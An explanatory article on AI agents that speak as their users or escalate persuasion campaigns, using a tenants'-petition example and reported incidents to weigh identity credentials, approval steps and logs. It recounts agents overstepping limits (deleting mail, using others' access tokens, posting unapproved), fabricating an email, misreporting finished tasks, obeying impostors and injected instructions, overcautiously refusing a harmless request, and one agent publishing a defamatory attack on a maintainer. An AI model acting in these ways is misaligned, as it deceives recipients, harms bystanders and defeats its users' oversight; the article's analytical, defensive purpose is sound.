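# AI agents that impersonate their users or escalate persuasion campaigns, and the identity and logging controls proposed against them

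## What a user hands over to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a mail account, a web browser or a code repository. Unlike a chatbot that only replies to its user, an agent can send text to other people. Two kinds of failure matter more now that people give agents access to their mail, bank accounts and publishing tools. An agent may speak as its user or another person without permission, or it may turn a limited persuasion task, such as collecting signatures, into a campaign that is wider, harsher or more deceptive than its user asked for. Engineers and companies have proposed controls against both, mainly credentials that identify the agent, human approval before messages go out, limits on sending, and logs.

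The user is the person the agent acts for. The operator is the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent. With a personal assistant, the user and operator are often the same person. A recipient is anyone else who receives the agent's messages or is affected by its actions. Delegation means giving an agent authority to act for the user while it remains a separate, identifiable actor. Much of what people do with agents today does not meet this definition because the agent is not identifiable as a separate actor.

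In an invented example, Ana runs a tenants' association in a building with a broken boiler. She gives an agent access to her mail account and a list of 200 named members, and tells it to ask them to sign a petition for the repair, writing to each of them at most twice over five days. Ana is the user and, since she set up the agent herself, also the operator. The recipients are the members and the landlord, whom the petition will affect even if nobody writes to him.

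### From a model's output to a sent message

The language model inside Ana's agent only produces text, and a separate program sends the mail. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes the process. The developer gives the model a list of available operations and the required input format for each. When the model picks an operation, it outputs a structured request, which in Ana's case is a call to a mail tool with an address, a subject line and a body. The developer's program (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers) carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The program then calls the model again with the full conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

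Ana's agent might first request the list of members, then message the first person on it, then check the inbox and find a reply. Each result is new text, and the next step depends on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares agents with service accounts, which companies use to run ordinary unattended software, and rates agents as the worse risk on two points. An agent chooses its actions at runtime from inputs that its developer never saw, and it can delegate to other agents. Ana approved the task but not the individual actions, because there was no list of them when she gave the instruction.

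The program that sends the message also needs proof that it may use Ana's account. This can be her password, but for mail it is more often an access token, a string that the mail provider issues after Ana clicks "allow" on a consent screen, under a widely used standard called OAuth. The model doesn't need to hold the token. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which an intermediary keeps the credentials and checks each request against what the user granted before carrying it out. This lowers the risk of a leaked credential and provides a place to enforce limits, but the message still comes from Ana's account.

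### Why the mail looks the same

A mail server authenticates the account sending a message but has no test for who wrote it. Google's *Method* page describes the command that sends a saved draft. The request names a mailbox, which the developer can enter as "me" to mean the authenticated user, and its body holds the draft. Neither part has to record whether a person or a model wrote the draft. Google's *IMAP, POP, and SMTP* explains that ordinary mail programs can sign in with the same kind of token, so Ana's phone and her agent can present much the same proof.

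The provider may well know which application a token belongs to, but it can't tell from this whether Ana has seen a particular note. An assistant uses the same application and the same permission to send a note she dictated word for word as it does to send one she has never seen.

*Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), the technical standard for the layout of an email, provides for this distinction with a "From" field for the author and a "Sender" field for whoever transmits the message. In its example, a secretary sends a message for someone else, so the secretary's address goes under "Sender" and the other person's under "From". The "Sender" field should be left out when the author also transmits the message, and its absence means that the two are the same. Under the standard, a message from Ana's agent that carries only "From: Ana" therefore declares that Ana both wrote and sent it.

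The format does not reserve these fields for humans. Bernstein, who has written mail-server software, quotes an older version of the standard, in which the sender could be a "person, system or process". Resnick's definition of an author likewise covers any person or system responsible for writing the message. But "responsible" is hard to apply when an agent drafts the text. Ana is plausibly the author of a text she reads and approves, much as an executive is the author of a letter that an assistant drafted. The standard gives no way to decide whether she is also the author when the agent writes and sends a reply to a member without her review.

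Gmail lets an account owner add a human helper as a delegate, who can read, send and delete mail but cannot change the password. According to Google's *Delegate & collaborate on email*, the delegate's own address appears on the messages they send. The owner can switch this off, and messages then look as though they came straight from the account, according to Brown University's *sent by settings for delegates and shared mailboxes*. An agent that holds Ana's own token, however, signs in as Ana, so there is no second address to show or hide.

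In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would block outside agents from acting inside customer accounts. The security reason, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, is that a bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent that has the customer's password from the customer. The agent has the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail.

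When an agent works under its user's login in a way that outside services cannot detect, specialists in digital identity call this "impersonation", even if the user asked for it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) uses the word this way and recommends replacing the practice with delegation tokens, which are credentials that name both the user and the agent. This is a narrow, technical sense. In the ordinary sense, an agent impersonates Ana when it acts so that other people take it for Ana. An agent that signs in as Ana but opens every message with "I am Ana's AI assistant" impersonates her to the mail server but not to the people who read the messages.

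### Ability, permission and assumed authority

When Ana clicks "allow", she gives the agent the technical ability to act. That ability is distinct from what she has permitted it to do, and from what a recipient will reasonably assume it is entitled to do. People often call all three "access", which causes a good deal of confusion.

What an agent can do depends on its credential, and credentials for mail are coarse. Google's published list of permissions that an application can request for a Gmail account includes "Send email on your behalf", but no permission on it restricts the recipients to a list, caps the number of messages or expires after five days. Ana also cannot let an application write drafts without letting it send them, because every permission on the list that covers drafts also covers sending. Her limits of 200 names, two messages and five days exist only in her typed instructions,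 unless the operator's software enforces them separately.

In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, points out that whoever can read a user's email can often get into their shopping and bank accounts too, because those services send password resets to the inbox. He sells products in this area and has an interest in the warning, but password resets do commonly work this way.

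*Delegation Rights* (2026) treats an agent as a proxy inside the user's account, with no right to be there beyond what the account holder has allowed. The agent may easily be able to do more than that. In the opinion piece *EqualAI CEO*, Vogel (2026), who heads an organisation that works on AI governance, retells a *Forbes* report about the investor Jason Yeh. He asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee. Vogel also cites another investor, Katie Jacobs Stanton, who said the same assistant sent an email for her without consulting her first, though she called the email innocuous. Both stories are users' own accounts, retold second-hand, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. They do show that whether an action did harm is a separate question from whether anyone permitted it. Vogel proposes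 that permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send from it.

A service may assume that an agent has all of its user's authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical medical example. A physician's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal treats the login as the physician's and opens every record, including a video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it produces a diagnosis from the written notes, with a standard caveat that it did not use all the available information. The physician overlooks the caveat. The agent was permitted to use the portal, but the error arose because the portal had no way to learn the agent's limits. South and colleagues find the same problem with limits that a user writes into a prompt, which are unreliable and are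 also never passed on to the service.

Ana's members are in the same position as the portal. Suppose one of them writes back to ask whether the association will pay for electric heaters until the boiler works, and the agent answers yes. The agent could send that answer because it had access to the mail account, but Ana never gave it permission to make such a promise. Still, the answer came from the chair's own address, in a thread about the boiler, and a tenant who relies on it and buys a heater has not been careless. The law of agency has long dealt with delegates who exceed their authority, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) applies this point to software.

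Under some companies' contracts, giving an agent access now counts as authorizing its actions. National Law Review reports that under a Chase agreement effective January 1, 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorizes everything it does, and the bank will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own. Wells Fargo's terms, effective November 24, 2026, likewise treat every transaction an agent initiates as authorized. These clauses allocate losses, but they don't establish that a customer who wanted a summary of her spending also wanted a transfer. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* also distinguishes giving an agent access from approving each of its actions.

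### Overreach, misuse and takeover

An agent that exceeds Ana's instructions can send a message from her account that she never wanted sent. In early 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. The agent deleted hundreds of emails against her instructions, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

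Cases where a person uses an agent to deceive are different. If Ana told her agent to write to tenants as the landlord's heating engineer, the agent would be following instructions and Ana would be the deceiver. National Law Review's list of the banks' worries separates agents that act beyond the customer's consent from fraud rings that use agents to multiply purchases and refunds.

An outsider can also take control of an agent. The best-known route is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An agent with a mailbox is exposed to this because anyone can write to it. Neely (2026), in *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)*, says the danger arises when untrusted content can trigger an authorised action with no effective control in between. Vogel mentions a cruder route, a since-patched flaw in the Mac app of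 Meta's assistant Muse that could have let malware already on a computer hijack the assistant.

A recipient usually cannot tell these cases apart, because the message that arrives may be identical. Telling them apart requires at least the user's instruction and a record of what the agent read before it acted. Without these, the bank reports of October 2026 are hard to interpret. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported that some agents seemed to act beyond their users' instructions and that some had contacted bank call centres. But IBTimes UK, relaying the reports, said that in many of the cases the customers had handed over their logins and given permission, while the banks had not agreed. Morgan Stanley said that it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. "Unauthorized" can mean that the bank objected or that the customer did, and the agent has exceeded its instructions only in the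 second case.

### What Ana did not say

The actions, recipients, channels, time and limits that a user has permitted make up the agent's scope. Ana's instruction is fairly precise by the standards of everyday requests. It names the people, the purpose and the period, and it allows at most 400 messages. It still leaves a good deal open:

- Ana said nothing about replies. If a member asks a question, does the answer count as one of that member's two messages? A journalist who has heard about the boiler may write in as well, and the journalist is not on the list of 200.
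- She gave no guidance on tone. A second message could be a friendly reminder, or it could tell a tenant that the neighbours have all signed and are wondering why she hasn't.
- She mentioned mail and did not rule out anything else. If the agent can also post on the association's web page or in a residents' chat group, her words neither permit that nor forbid it.
- She did not say whether the agent may sign as Ana.

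A neighbour helping with the petition would settle most of this by asking her, or by knowing her. The agent may ask too, if its operator has set it up to. Otherwise it picks a next step and so decides for her.

The signature is the least obvious of these gaps because Ana may think she has already dealt with it. She told the agent to write from her account, so her name will appear in the "From" line of every message. But that instruction does not settle whether the agent may sign messages "Ana", write that "I" spent last night without heating, or answer "yes" when a member asks whether it is really her.

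## Speaking as the user without permission

Suppose Ana's agent answers a member's question about the petition, signs the email "Ana" and sends it before she has seen it. Whether the agent has impersonated her depends on whether she permitted the message and whether the member could tell that an agent wrote it. These are separate questions, because an agent can send a message nobody asked for but label it as machine-written, or send an approved message with no sign that a machine was involved. They are easy to confuse because the worst cases lack both permission and disclosure.

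An agent needs permission for the particular message, including its words, its recipient and the name it is signed with. Access to the mail account isn't enough. Disclosure depends on what an ordinary recipient would understand from the message and its context, so a log entry on Ana's computer doesn't disclose anything to the member who reads the mail.

The easiest combination is a message that the user ordered and the agent signed as itself. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with AI agents that had their own email accounts. The researchers gave the agents the names of people in the laboratory and told them to send each one a greeting. An email in one of the study's accounts has the subject line "Hello from Ash - Autonomous AI Agent", which identifies the sender as an AI agent. The table shows this case alongside the other three combinations.

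| | The recipient can tell that an agent wrote it | The recipient cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **The user permitted the message** | Greetings that researchers told their agents to send | Approved ghostwriting: Ana reads a draft, approves it and sends it under her own name |
| **The user did not permit it** | An agent's post on an internal forum at Meta, March 2026 | A mail that the assistant Instinct sent from an investor's account, August 2026 (if it carried no label) |

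### Is approved ghostwriting impersonation?

Ana reads the agent's draft, changes a word and approves it, and the email goes out signed "Ana" with no mention of the agent. Taken literally, the ordinary sense of impersonation covers this, because the member believes that Ana wrote to him herself. He may give the note more weight because he thinks the chair cared enough about his signature to spend ten minutes writing to him. The agent can produce 200 such notes before Ana could finish two, so every member may draw the same wrong conclusion.

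The opposing argument is that the member is right about who is addressing him. Ana has read and adopted the words in the mail, so any promise in it is hers. People have long accepted this from politicians with speechwriters. The member is wrong only about how she composed the mail, which letter-writers have rarely had to disclose.

The second argument seems the stronger one for a message that the user has read. It weakens as the user reads less, for instance if Ana approves 200 drafts in a row without opening most of them. It fails in a live exchange, where the agent chats as "Ana" and she sees the conversation the next day. If the member asks whether he is really talking to Ana, "yes" is false even if Ana told the agent to say it. Ana's consent to an agent using her name cannot waive the member's objection to being deceived.

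AI models may draw the line somewhere else. Shapira and colleagues report that a researcher asked an agent to send her an email that appeared to come from her own address. The agent refused, called the request email spoofing (forging a sender's address) and kept refusing when researchers explained that the exercise was harmless. If the address was hers, the email would have fooled nobody, since she was the only recipient, but the agent had good reason to be careful because it couldn't check whose address it was. Another agent in the study, Jarvis, managed a fictional user's mailbox and sent ordinary emails from it on instruction. Forging an address is technically very different from using a real login, but a recipient may be unable to tell which one produced the message.

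### The Instinct mail and the Meta post

Katie Jacobs Stanton, an investor who founded Moxxie Ventures, connected her email account to the assistant Instinct while it was open only to a limited group of users. The assistant sent an email without consulting her. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the email to 21 August 2026. "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero," Stanton wrote in a post that Captain Compliance reproduces, and she disconnected her email. Instinct's operator, Spear Street Technology, later said that it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions. In that reply, the company neither confirmed nor disputed her account of this email.

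Stanton's word is the only evidence that the assistant lacked permission, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. Disclosure is less certain, because the database entry does not record whether the email mentioned the assistant. An unlabeled email from her own account would look like hers, so the table includes the case only on the condition that the email did not mention the assistant.

OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an entry in a monitor that tracks news about AI failures, overstates the event by reporting that Instinct sent "emails", in a summary marked "AI generated". SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* reports only one user and one email, which matches Stanton's account. The OECD entry also classes the matter as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because nobody has documented any actual harm.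 That classification makes sense only if losing control over what is sent in one's own name is not itself a harm, and Stanton plainly thought it was, however harmless the text.

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent then posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they weren't cleared to see. According to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, the company rated the incident a "SEV1", its second-highest severity level. The engineer had asked for the analysis, so accounts that describe the agent as acting on its own are right only about the posting.

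The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes the post as "labeled as AI-generated". In a statement to The Verge that Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) reproduces, a Meta spokesperson pointed to a disclaimer in the footer and to the employee's own reply in the thread. The spokesperson also shifted the blame to the person who followed the advice, so Meta had an interest in stressing the label. Still, the accounts agree that the post was labeled, which means the agent published without permission but did not impersonate the engineer.

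The "AI-generated" label did not prevent the harm. According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent*, the person who asked the question acted on the answer, and Meta says this person knew a bot had replied. A reader in that position might still assume that the engineer running the agent had looked at the answer before the agent posted it, because the label doesn't show whether anyone had.

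An agent can also lack permission from someone other than its user. Olejnik's *When your AI agent publishes internal data* describes a case on ClawdINT, a site he runs where AI agents publish assessments of current events. An agent that apparently had access to a security firm's internal platform published an assessment based on material it found there, with the source correctly marked. Olejnik took it down when the platform's vendor asked him to. Visitors to such a site expect agents to write the contents, so nobody was misled about the author. The agent's user may well have wanted it to publish, but could not give permission on behalf of the firm whose material it used.

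### What a recipient can check

Recipients can sometimes tell that an agent wrote to them, but they can rarely tell whether anyone permitted it to. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces an email he received, signed "Tenner (the agent)", about the traps that websites set for automated sign-ups. Fast Company reports that the researcher Henry Shevlin received a similar email about one of his recent papers. The sender identified itself as Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, running as an autonomous agent.

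Neither message shows whether a person ordered it, approved the wording or knew about it. The labels don't prove that an agent wrote the messages either, since a person could type the same words. Tenner's mail invites Schneier to verify the sender on a website, but this would show at most that the writer controls the website. The message to Shevlin identifies its writer as a language model only in the second paragraph, so someone who read just the opening lines would probably have taken the writer for a human academic.

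### Words the user never wrote

An agent with permission to send a message may still put words into it that the user never supplied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes tasks on a simulated computer that testers had altered to make the intended solution impossible. One task was to forward an email that was not in the user's inbox. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote the missing email itself, using made-up information, and sent it.

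Ana might ask her agent to forward the landlord's letter about the repair date to all the members. If there is no such letter, an agent that behaves this way will write one, with a plausible date. Ana did permit a message to the members about the repair date, but this one misrepresents her because they will believe she has seen a letter and is passing it on. If the text looks like a forwarded email, it also misrepresents the landlord, because they will believe the landlord wrote it.

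It is hard to say how often this happens. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.6 "frequently" used workarounds on these impossible tasks, more often than earlier models did. Unlike them, it continued even when the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, discouraged it. The invented email is one of several examples, some of them much milder, such as creating a code repository when the one a task involved did not exist. In a risk report quoted by NDTV, Anthropic says that the model sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks only in "rare instances". The two statements are compatible, since the first covers workarounds of every kind on tasks built to have no solution. Neither gives a rate for everyday work, where missing messages are fairly common.

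The user may not learn of the fabrication by asking the agent. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents often reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One agent, Ash, told a researcher that it had deleted her secret, but Ash's owner could still see the email containing the secret in the provider's mailbox. An agent that has made up a letter may likewise report that it forwarded the letter as instructed.

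### Using someone else's credential

Anthropic's staff used early versions of Opus 4.6 for their own work before its release and reported what surprised them. In one case the model had to open a pull request (a proposal to change shared code) on GitHub but was not logged in. It searched an internal system, found an access token that someone had left there, and used it rather than asking its user to log in. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to someone else.

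GitHub attributes an account's actions to its owner. The person on record for that pull request would therefore be a bystander who had not given the agent a task and had no reason to watch it. The bystander is worse off than Stanton, who at least knew that Instinct was connected to her mail. Anyone who later investigated the change would start with the wrong person, who could truthfully deny knowing about it.

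In another case, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for Slack, the workplace chat service, on the computer it was running on, and used it to ask a bot a question in a public channel from its user's account. This is closer to what Instinct did, since the message appeared under the user's own name. It was also less clear what the model was allowed to do, because staff had deliberately given it broad permissions on that machine, though they had not told it to speak for the user in front of colleagues. In both cases the user wanted the task done, but the agent lacked permission to act under the name it used.

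The individual incidents are easier to believe because Anthropic is reporting unflattering behaviour by its own product. Staff sent in hundreds of observations. Anthropic also had another of its models review about a tenth of the actions that Opus 4.6 took in internal coding work, which revealed further cases of aggressive token-gathering. Anthropic calls such incidents "occasional", so they happened more than once, but the word is too vague for outsiders to work out how often.

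Later models have not clearly solved the problem. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of test findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, lists cases in which the model obtained credentials for messaging and code-hosting services and published confidential code against the user's intent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Mythos 5, acknowledges that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties", which leaves open how much of the old behaviour remains.

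Agents sometimes decline to use access they have. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, Jarvis shared storage with the mail server and could probably have edited stored mail directly. A researcher pressed it to do so, on the pretext that a bank account number in one email was wrong. Jarvis refused and would handle mail only through the proper interface. But Jarvis was resisting pressure from an outsider, while Opus 4.6 was trying to finish a job its own user had given it. An agent that resists outsiders could still misuse access to complete its user's task.

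### Obeying someone who poses as the user

An agent that faithfully follows its user's instructions is safe for the user only if it can recognise the user. *Agents of Chaos* is the most detailed test of this so far. Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on OpenClaw, the open-source software that deleted Summer Yue's mail. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer, a mail account and access to Discord, a chat service where people and agents shared channels. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and held authority over it. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

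One researcher kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash treated the requests as suspicious and referred him to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed his display name to "Chris". This failed in the same channel because Ash checked the permanent user ID behind the name, which had not changed. He then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier exchange and accepted him as Chris based on his display name and manner. Ash deleted the files containing its memory and instructions on his orders. He was also able to change its name and reassign administrative access.

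After the two weeks had ended, another researcher used the same disguise. Posing as Chris, she described an invented emergency to Ash, accused a named man of planning violence and told Ash to spread the warning as widely as it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but its account had been suspended for unrelated reasons. Within minutes, recipients of the email were asking the researchers about it.

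Ash sent that mail as itself, so the recipients could tell that an agent had written it, but neither they nor Ash could tell that Chris had no part in it. A record of permission is only as reliable as the agent's method of identifying the person who gives it. Any record Ash kept would show an order from "Chris", and someone who checked it later would conclude that the message was permitted.

The researchers often got what they asked for without impersonating anyone. One who was not Ash's owner claimed to be short of time, and Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Jarvis refused to give a researcher a social security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the full email that contained it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, most recently or most coercively. But when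 the same researcher asked Doug and Mira, the two agents that used Opus 4.6, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira about the pattern, and Mira agreed to be stricter.

A researcher also emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both correctly refused to believe it. To confirm their judgement, they then asked Andy's Discord account whether it was still Andy, although a thief in control of the account would have given the same answer. They also turned down other kinds of proof the researcher offered, such as photographs. Doug reasoned that a stranger should not choose what counts as proof. That is sensible, but it means that a real owner who had lost his accounts would have had no way to regain control of his agents.

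The study shows that these failures can happen but, as Shapira and colleagues state explicitly, does not estimate how often. They were looking for single counterexamples and did not report every failed attempt. Several of them tried to pass as an owner and failed before one succeeded. The agents also ran on early, buggy software, with unrestricted access to their own machines and no limits on which tools they could use. A commercial assistant with tighter settings might have resisted more of these attempts, though an attacker can also keep trying until one works.

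### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An impostor has to talk to the agent, whereas an attacker using prompt injection may only need to plant a line in a web page, a shared document or an incoming email. This works because a language model receives the user's instructions, the conversation so far and the contents of a newly opened email as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes. The software may mark where each part came from, but those marks are also text, and the model has no independent way to verify them. If an email to Ana's agent contains a line telling it to send the member list to some address, the model has to judge from context that the line is part of the email and not an order from Ana.

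Shapira and colleagues produced a slow version of this. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added invented holidays with their own customs. Ash followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and sending mail that nobody had authorised. When the researcher added a list of banned members, Ash removed people from the server. It also shared the link with another agent, Jarvis, unprompted, so the document could influence Jarvis too.

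Whether developers can fix prompt injection is disputed. Shapira and colleagues call it a structural feature of these systems rather than a bug, because instructions and data arrive in the same form. Yet in the same study an agent resisted several cruder attempts, including fake system settings and instructions in encoded text or an image. It decoded or inspected the content, identified the attack and refused. Models have also been improving. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

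Both positions can be right, because a model can get better at spotting suspicious text and still have no proof of who wrote a given line. The crude attempts failed because they looked like attacks, whereas the constitution looked like a friendly project that Ash had helped write, and its holidays seemed harmless until someone asked what they required. A low failure rate on a benchmark is useful, but an agent with an open mailbox will receive many messages, and some senders will adapt to whatever the model has learned to refuse.

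Security engineers call the result a confused deputy, an older term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The program need not be malicious or faulty, because it takes only actions it is permitted to take, though for the wrong person. Prompt injection is one way to trick a program like this, and it does much less damage with a chatbot that has no tools and so has little authority to misuse.

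An attacker can also confuse a deputy without hidden text. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, Schneier (2026) relays a report about Meta's AI support assistant, which could change the details of people's Instagram accounts. A video showed someone asking the assistant to attach a new email address to an account that was not theirs. The assistant confirmed that the person controlled the new address, but not that they owned the account, and then let them set a new password. The attacker had no permission to change the account, but the assistant did, and it made the change when asked. Instagram said it had fixed the problem, and it remains unclear how many accounts attackers took over.

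An agent that can start another agent can also pass on its user's authority. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a blog post about an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. A developer authorises Cline to act for them, and the compromised Cline passes that authority to a separate agent that the developer "never evaluated, never configured, and never consented to". If the second agent uses the developer's credentials, outside services will record its actions as the developer's.

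## Going beyond the persuasion that was asked for

Even if Ana's agent labels every email as its own and writes only because she told it to, it could still run a campaign that embarrasses her. A persuasion campaign is a series of messages or publications meant to change what people believe or do. It escalates when it grows beyond its scope, for example by reaching people the user didn't name or making threats she didn't authorise. A reminder on the third day doubles the number of emails a member gets, but it isn't escalation because Ana allowed two messages per member, so it is within the scope.

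### Seven dimensions of escalation

A campaign can become "wider" or "harsher" in several ways, and any one of them can happen without the others. The table shows Ana's agent going one step further in each way and compares that step with her limits of 200 listed members, two messages each and five days.

| Dimension | What grows | One step by Ana's agent | Does it break a limit she stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
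| **Audience** | The set of people the campaign reaches | It writes to tenants in the landlord's other building | Yes, they are not on her list |
| **Volume** | The number of messages | It sends a member a third email | Yes, she allowed two |
| **Channel** | The means of reaching people | It posts the petition in the residents' chat group | No, she mentioned mail but ruled nothing out |
| **Pressure** | What a person stands to lose by refusing | It warns that the association will publish the names of members who haven't signed | No |
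| **Falsehood** | Untrue or invented claims | It says the law forces a repair once 150 tenants sign | No |
| **Number of identities** | The people who seem to be speaking | It signs one of the permitted emails as a neighbour who doesn't exist | No |
| **Target** | Attacks on a person in place of arguments about the issue | It writes that the landlord ignores the boiler because he despises his tenants | No |

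Only the steps in audience and volume break a limit Ana stated. A message on the sixth day would break her time limit. A program can check these limits by comparing an address with a list, counting emails or reading a clock. The other five steps depend on what a message says or where the agent posts it.

Ana might not mind the post in the chat group. She would surely object to the other four, but she hadn't forbidden them because people don't think to tell a helper not to invent a law. A sensible reading of the scope includes her stated limits and those that almost any user would take for granted, such as not lying to the members. A scope limited to what she typed would lead to the absurd conclusion that the invented law isn't escalation. Including everything she would have wanted would also be a problem, because the agent and anyone reviewing the campaign later would have to guess at her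 wishes. The agent should ask about cases that remain doubtful, like the chat group.

The dimensions also affect each other. The chat post is a third message for members who have already had two emails, and it may also reach tenants who aren't on the list. An agent that replaces 400 polite notes with 20 threats sends fewer messages but makes the campaign much worse.

A petition can name someone without attacking him. This one has to mention the landlord because he owns the boiler, and "he hasn't answered three letters" is a point about the repair, if it's true. "He despises his tenants" is a guess about his motives that no member can check, and the case for a working boiler doesn't depend on it.

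### The rejected contribution to matplotlib

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, and people download it about 130 million times a month. Volunteers called maintainers decide which changes go into it. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, wrote four blog posts about what an AI agent did to him, beginning with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). AI coding tools had brought the project a surge of poor contributions, so the maintainers had begun requiring a human to take part in any new code and show that they understood it.

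In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, using the GitHub account "crabby-rathbun", opened a pull request that would have made the library slightly faster. It was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", which the project had set aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself, and he says that measuring it and writing it up took longer than making the change would have. He did this to give a newcomer some practice, and he considered the effort wasted on an agent. He closed the request on 10 February, according to a news report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*.

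Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, reports that the agent answered in the same thread with a link to a blog post and the words "Judge the code, not the coder". The post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. The agent had gone through Shambaugh's own contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite. It claimed that he was insecure, felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". It had also searched the web for personal information about him and used what it found to argue that he was better than this.

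The agent was right to complain that Shambaugh had closed the request because an AI agent had submitted it, not because he had found a fault in the code. But the complaint also included speculation about his psychology and, he says, invented details presented as facts.

In a second post, "Two Hours of War", the agent listed lessons it had learned from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It then posted an apology, which begins "I crossed a line" in the copy kept by Longterm Wiki. All three posts have the date 11 February in their web addresses. The attack stayed online after the apology.

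A pull request is a small act of persuasion, since it asks a maintainer to accept a change. Within a day, the agent had escalated from that request along five of the seven dimensions. Its audience grew from the people following one thread to anyone on the web, and its channel changed from GitHub to a public blog. Refusing the code now put Shambaugh's reputation at risk. The agent also added false claims and shifted its focus from the code to Shambaugh himself. The other two dimensions hardly changed, because it published only two hostile posts and used one name throughout, identifying itself as an OpenClaw agent. Evidently, an agent can do this kind of harm with few messages and no disguise.

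Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post and not to his account or the GitHub thread. The figure is rough because it is an informal count by the person under attack. Still, it is plausible that readers sent straight to the agent's post were more likely to side with it, because few people check the background of a well-written complaint. The news site Ars Technica also spread false material about the case when it published quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It admitted that an AI tool had generated them and retracted the article.

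The agent's pressure did not get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone.

### What the operator had told the agent

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh reproduces parts of the operator's statement in the last of the four posts on The Shamblog. The operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" and said the agent's main job was to act as an "autonomous scientific coder" that would find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts, so, unlike Ana's agent, it never wrote from its operator's address.

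The operator had told the agent to schedule its own recurring jobs, such as looking for projects to work on, checking GitHub for mentions and responding to issues. It was also supposed to blog frequently about its work and document its dealings with people on GitHub. The operator could then read the blog instead of getting messages.

Most of the operator's messages were only a few words long. When the agent reported that someone had commented on one of its contributions, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they did not order the attack or read it before the agent posted it. When the agent told them about the angry reaction, they answered "you should act more professional" and, by their own account, nothing else. They then left the agent running for six days and have not explained why. Their apology to Shambaugh, as quoted in The Decoder's *The operator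 behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, is conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

The operator also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, a plain text file that OpenClaw agents read at the start of each session and can edit. The standard version includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." MJ Rathbun's version replaces the second sentence with a claim that the agent is important and "a scientific programming God", and changes the advice to have opinions into advice to have strong ones. Other lines tell the agent not to stand down when it is right, not to let humans or AI bully it, and to champion free speech. The text under the heading "The Only Real Rule" reads, "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

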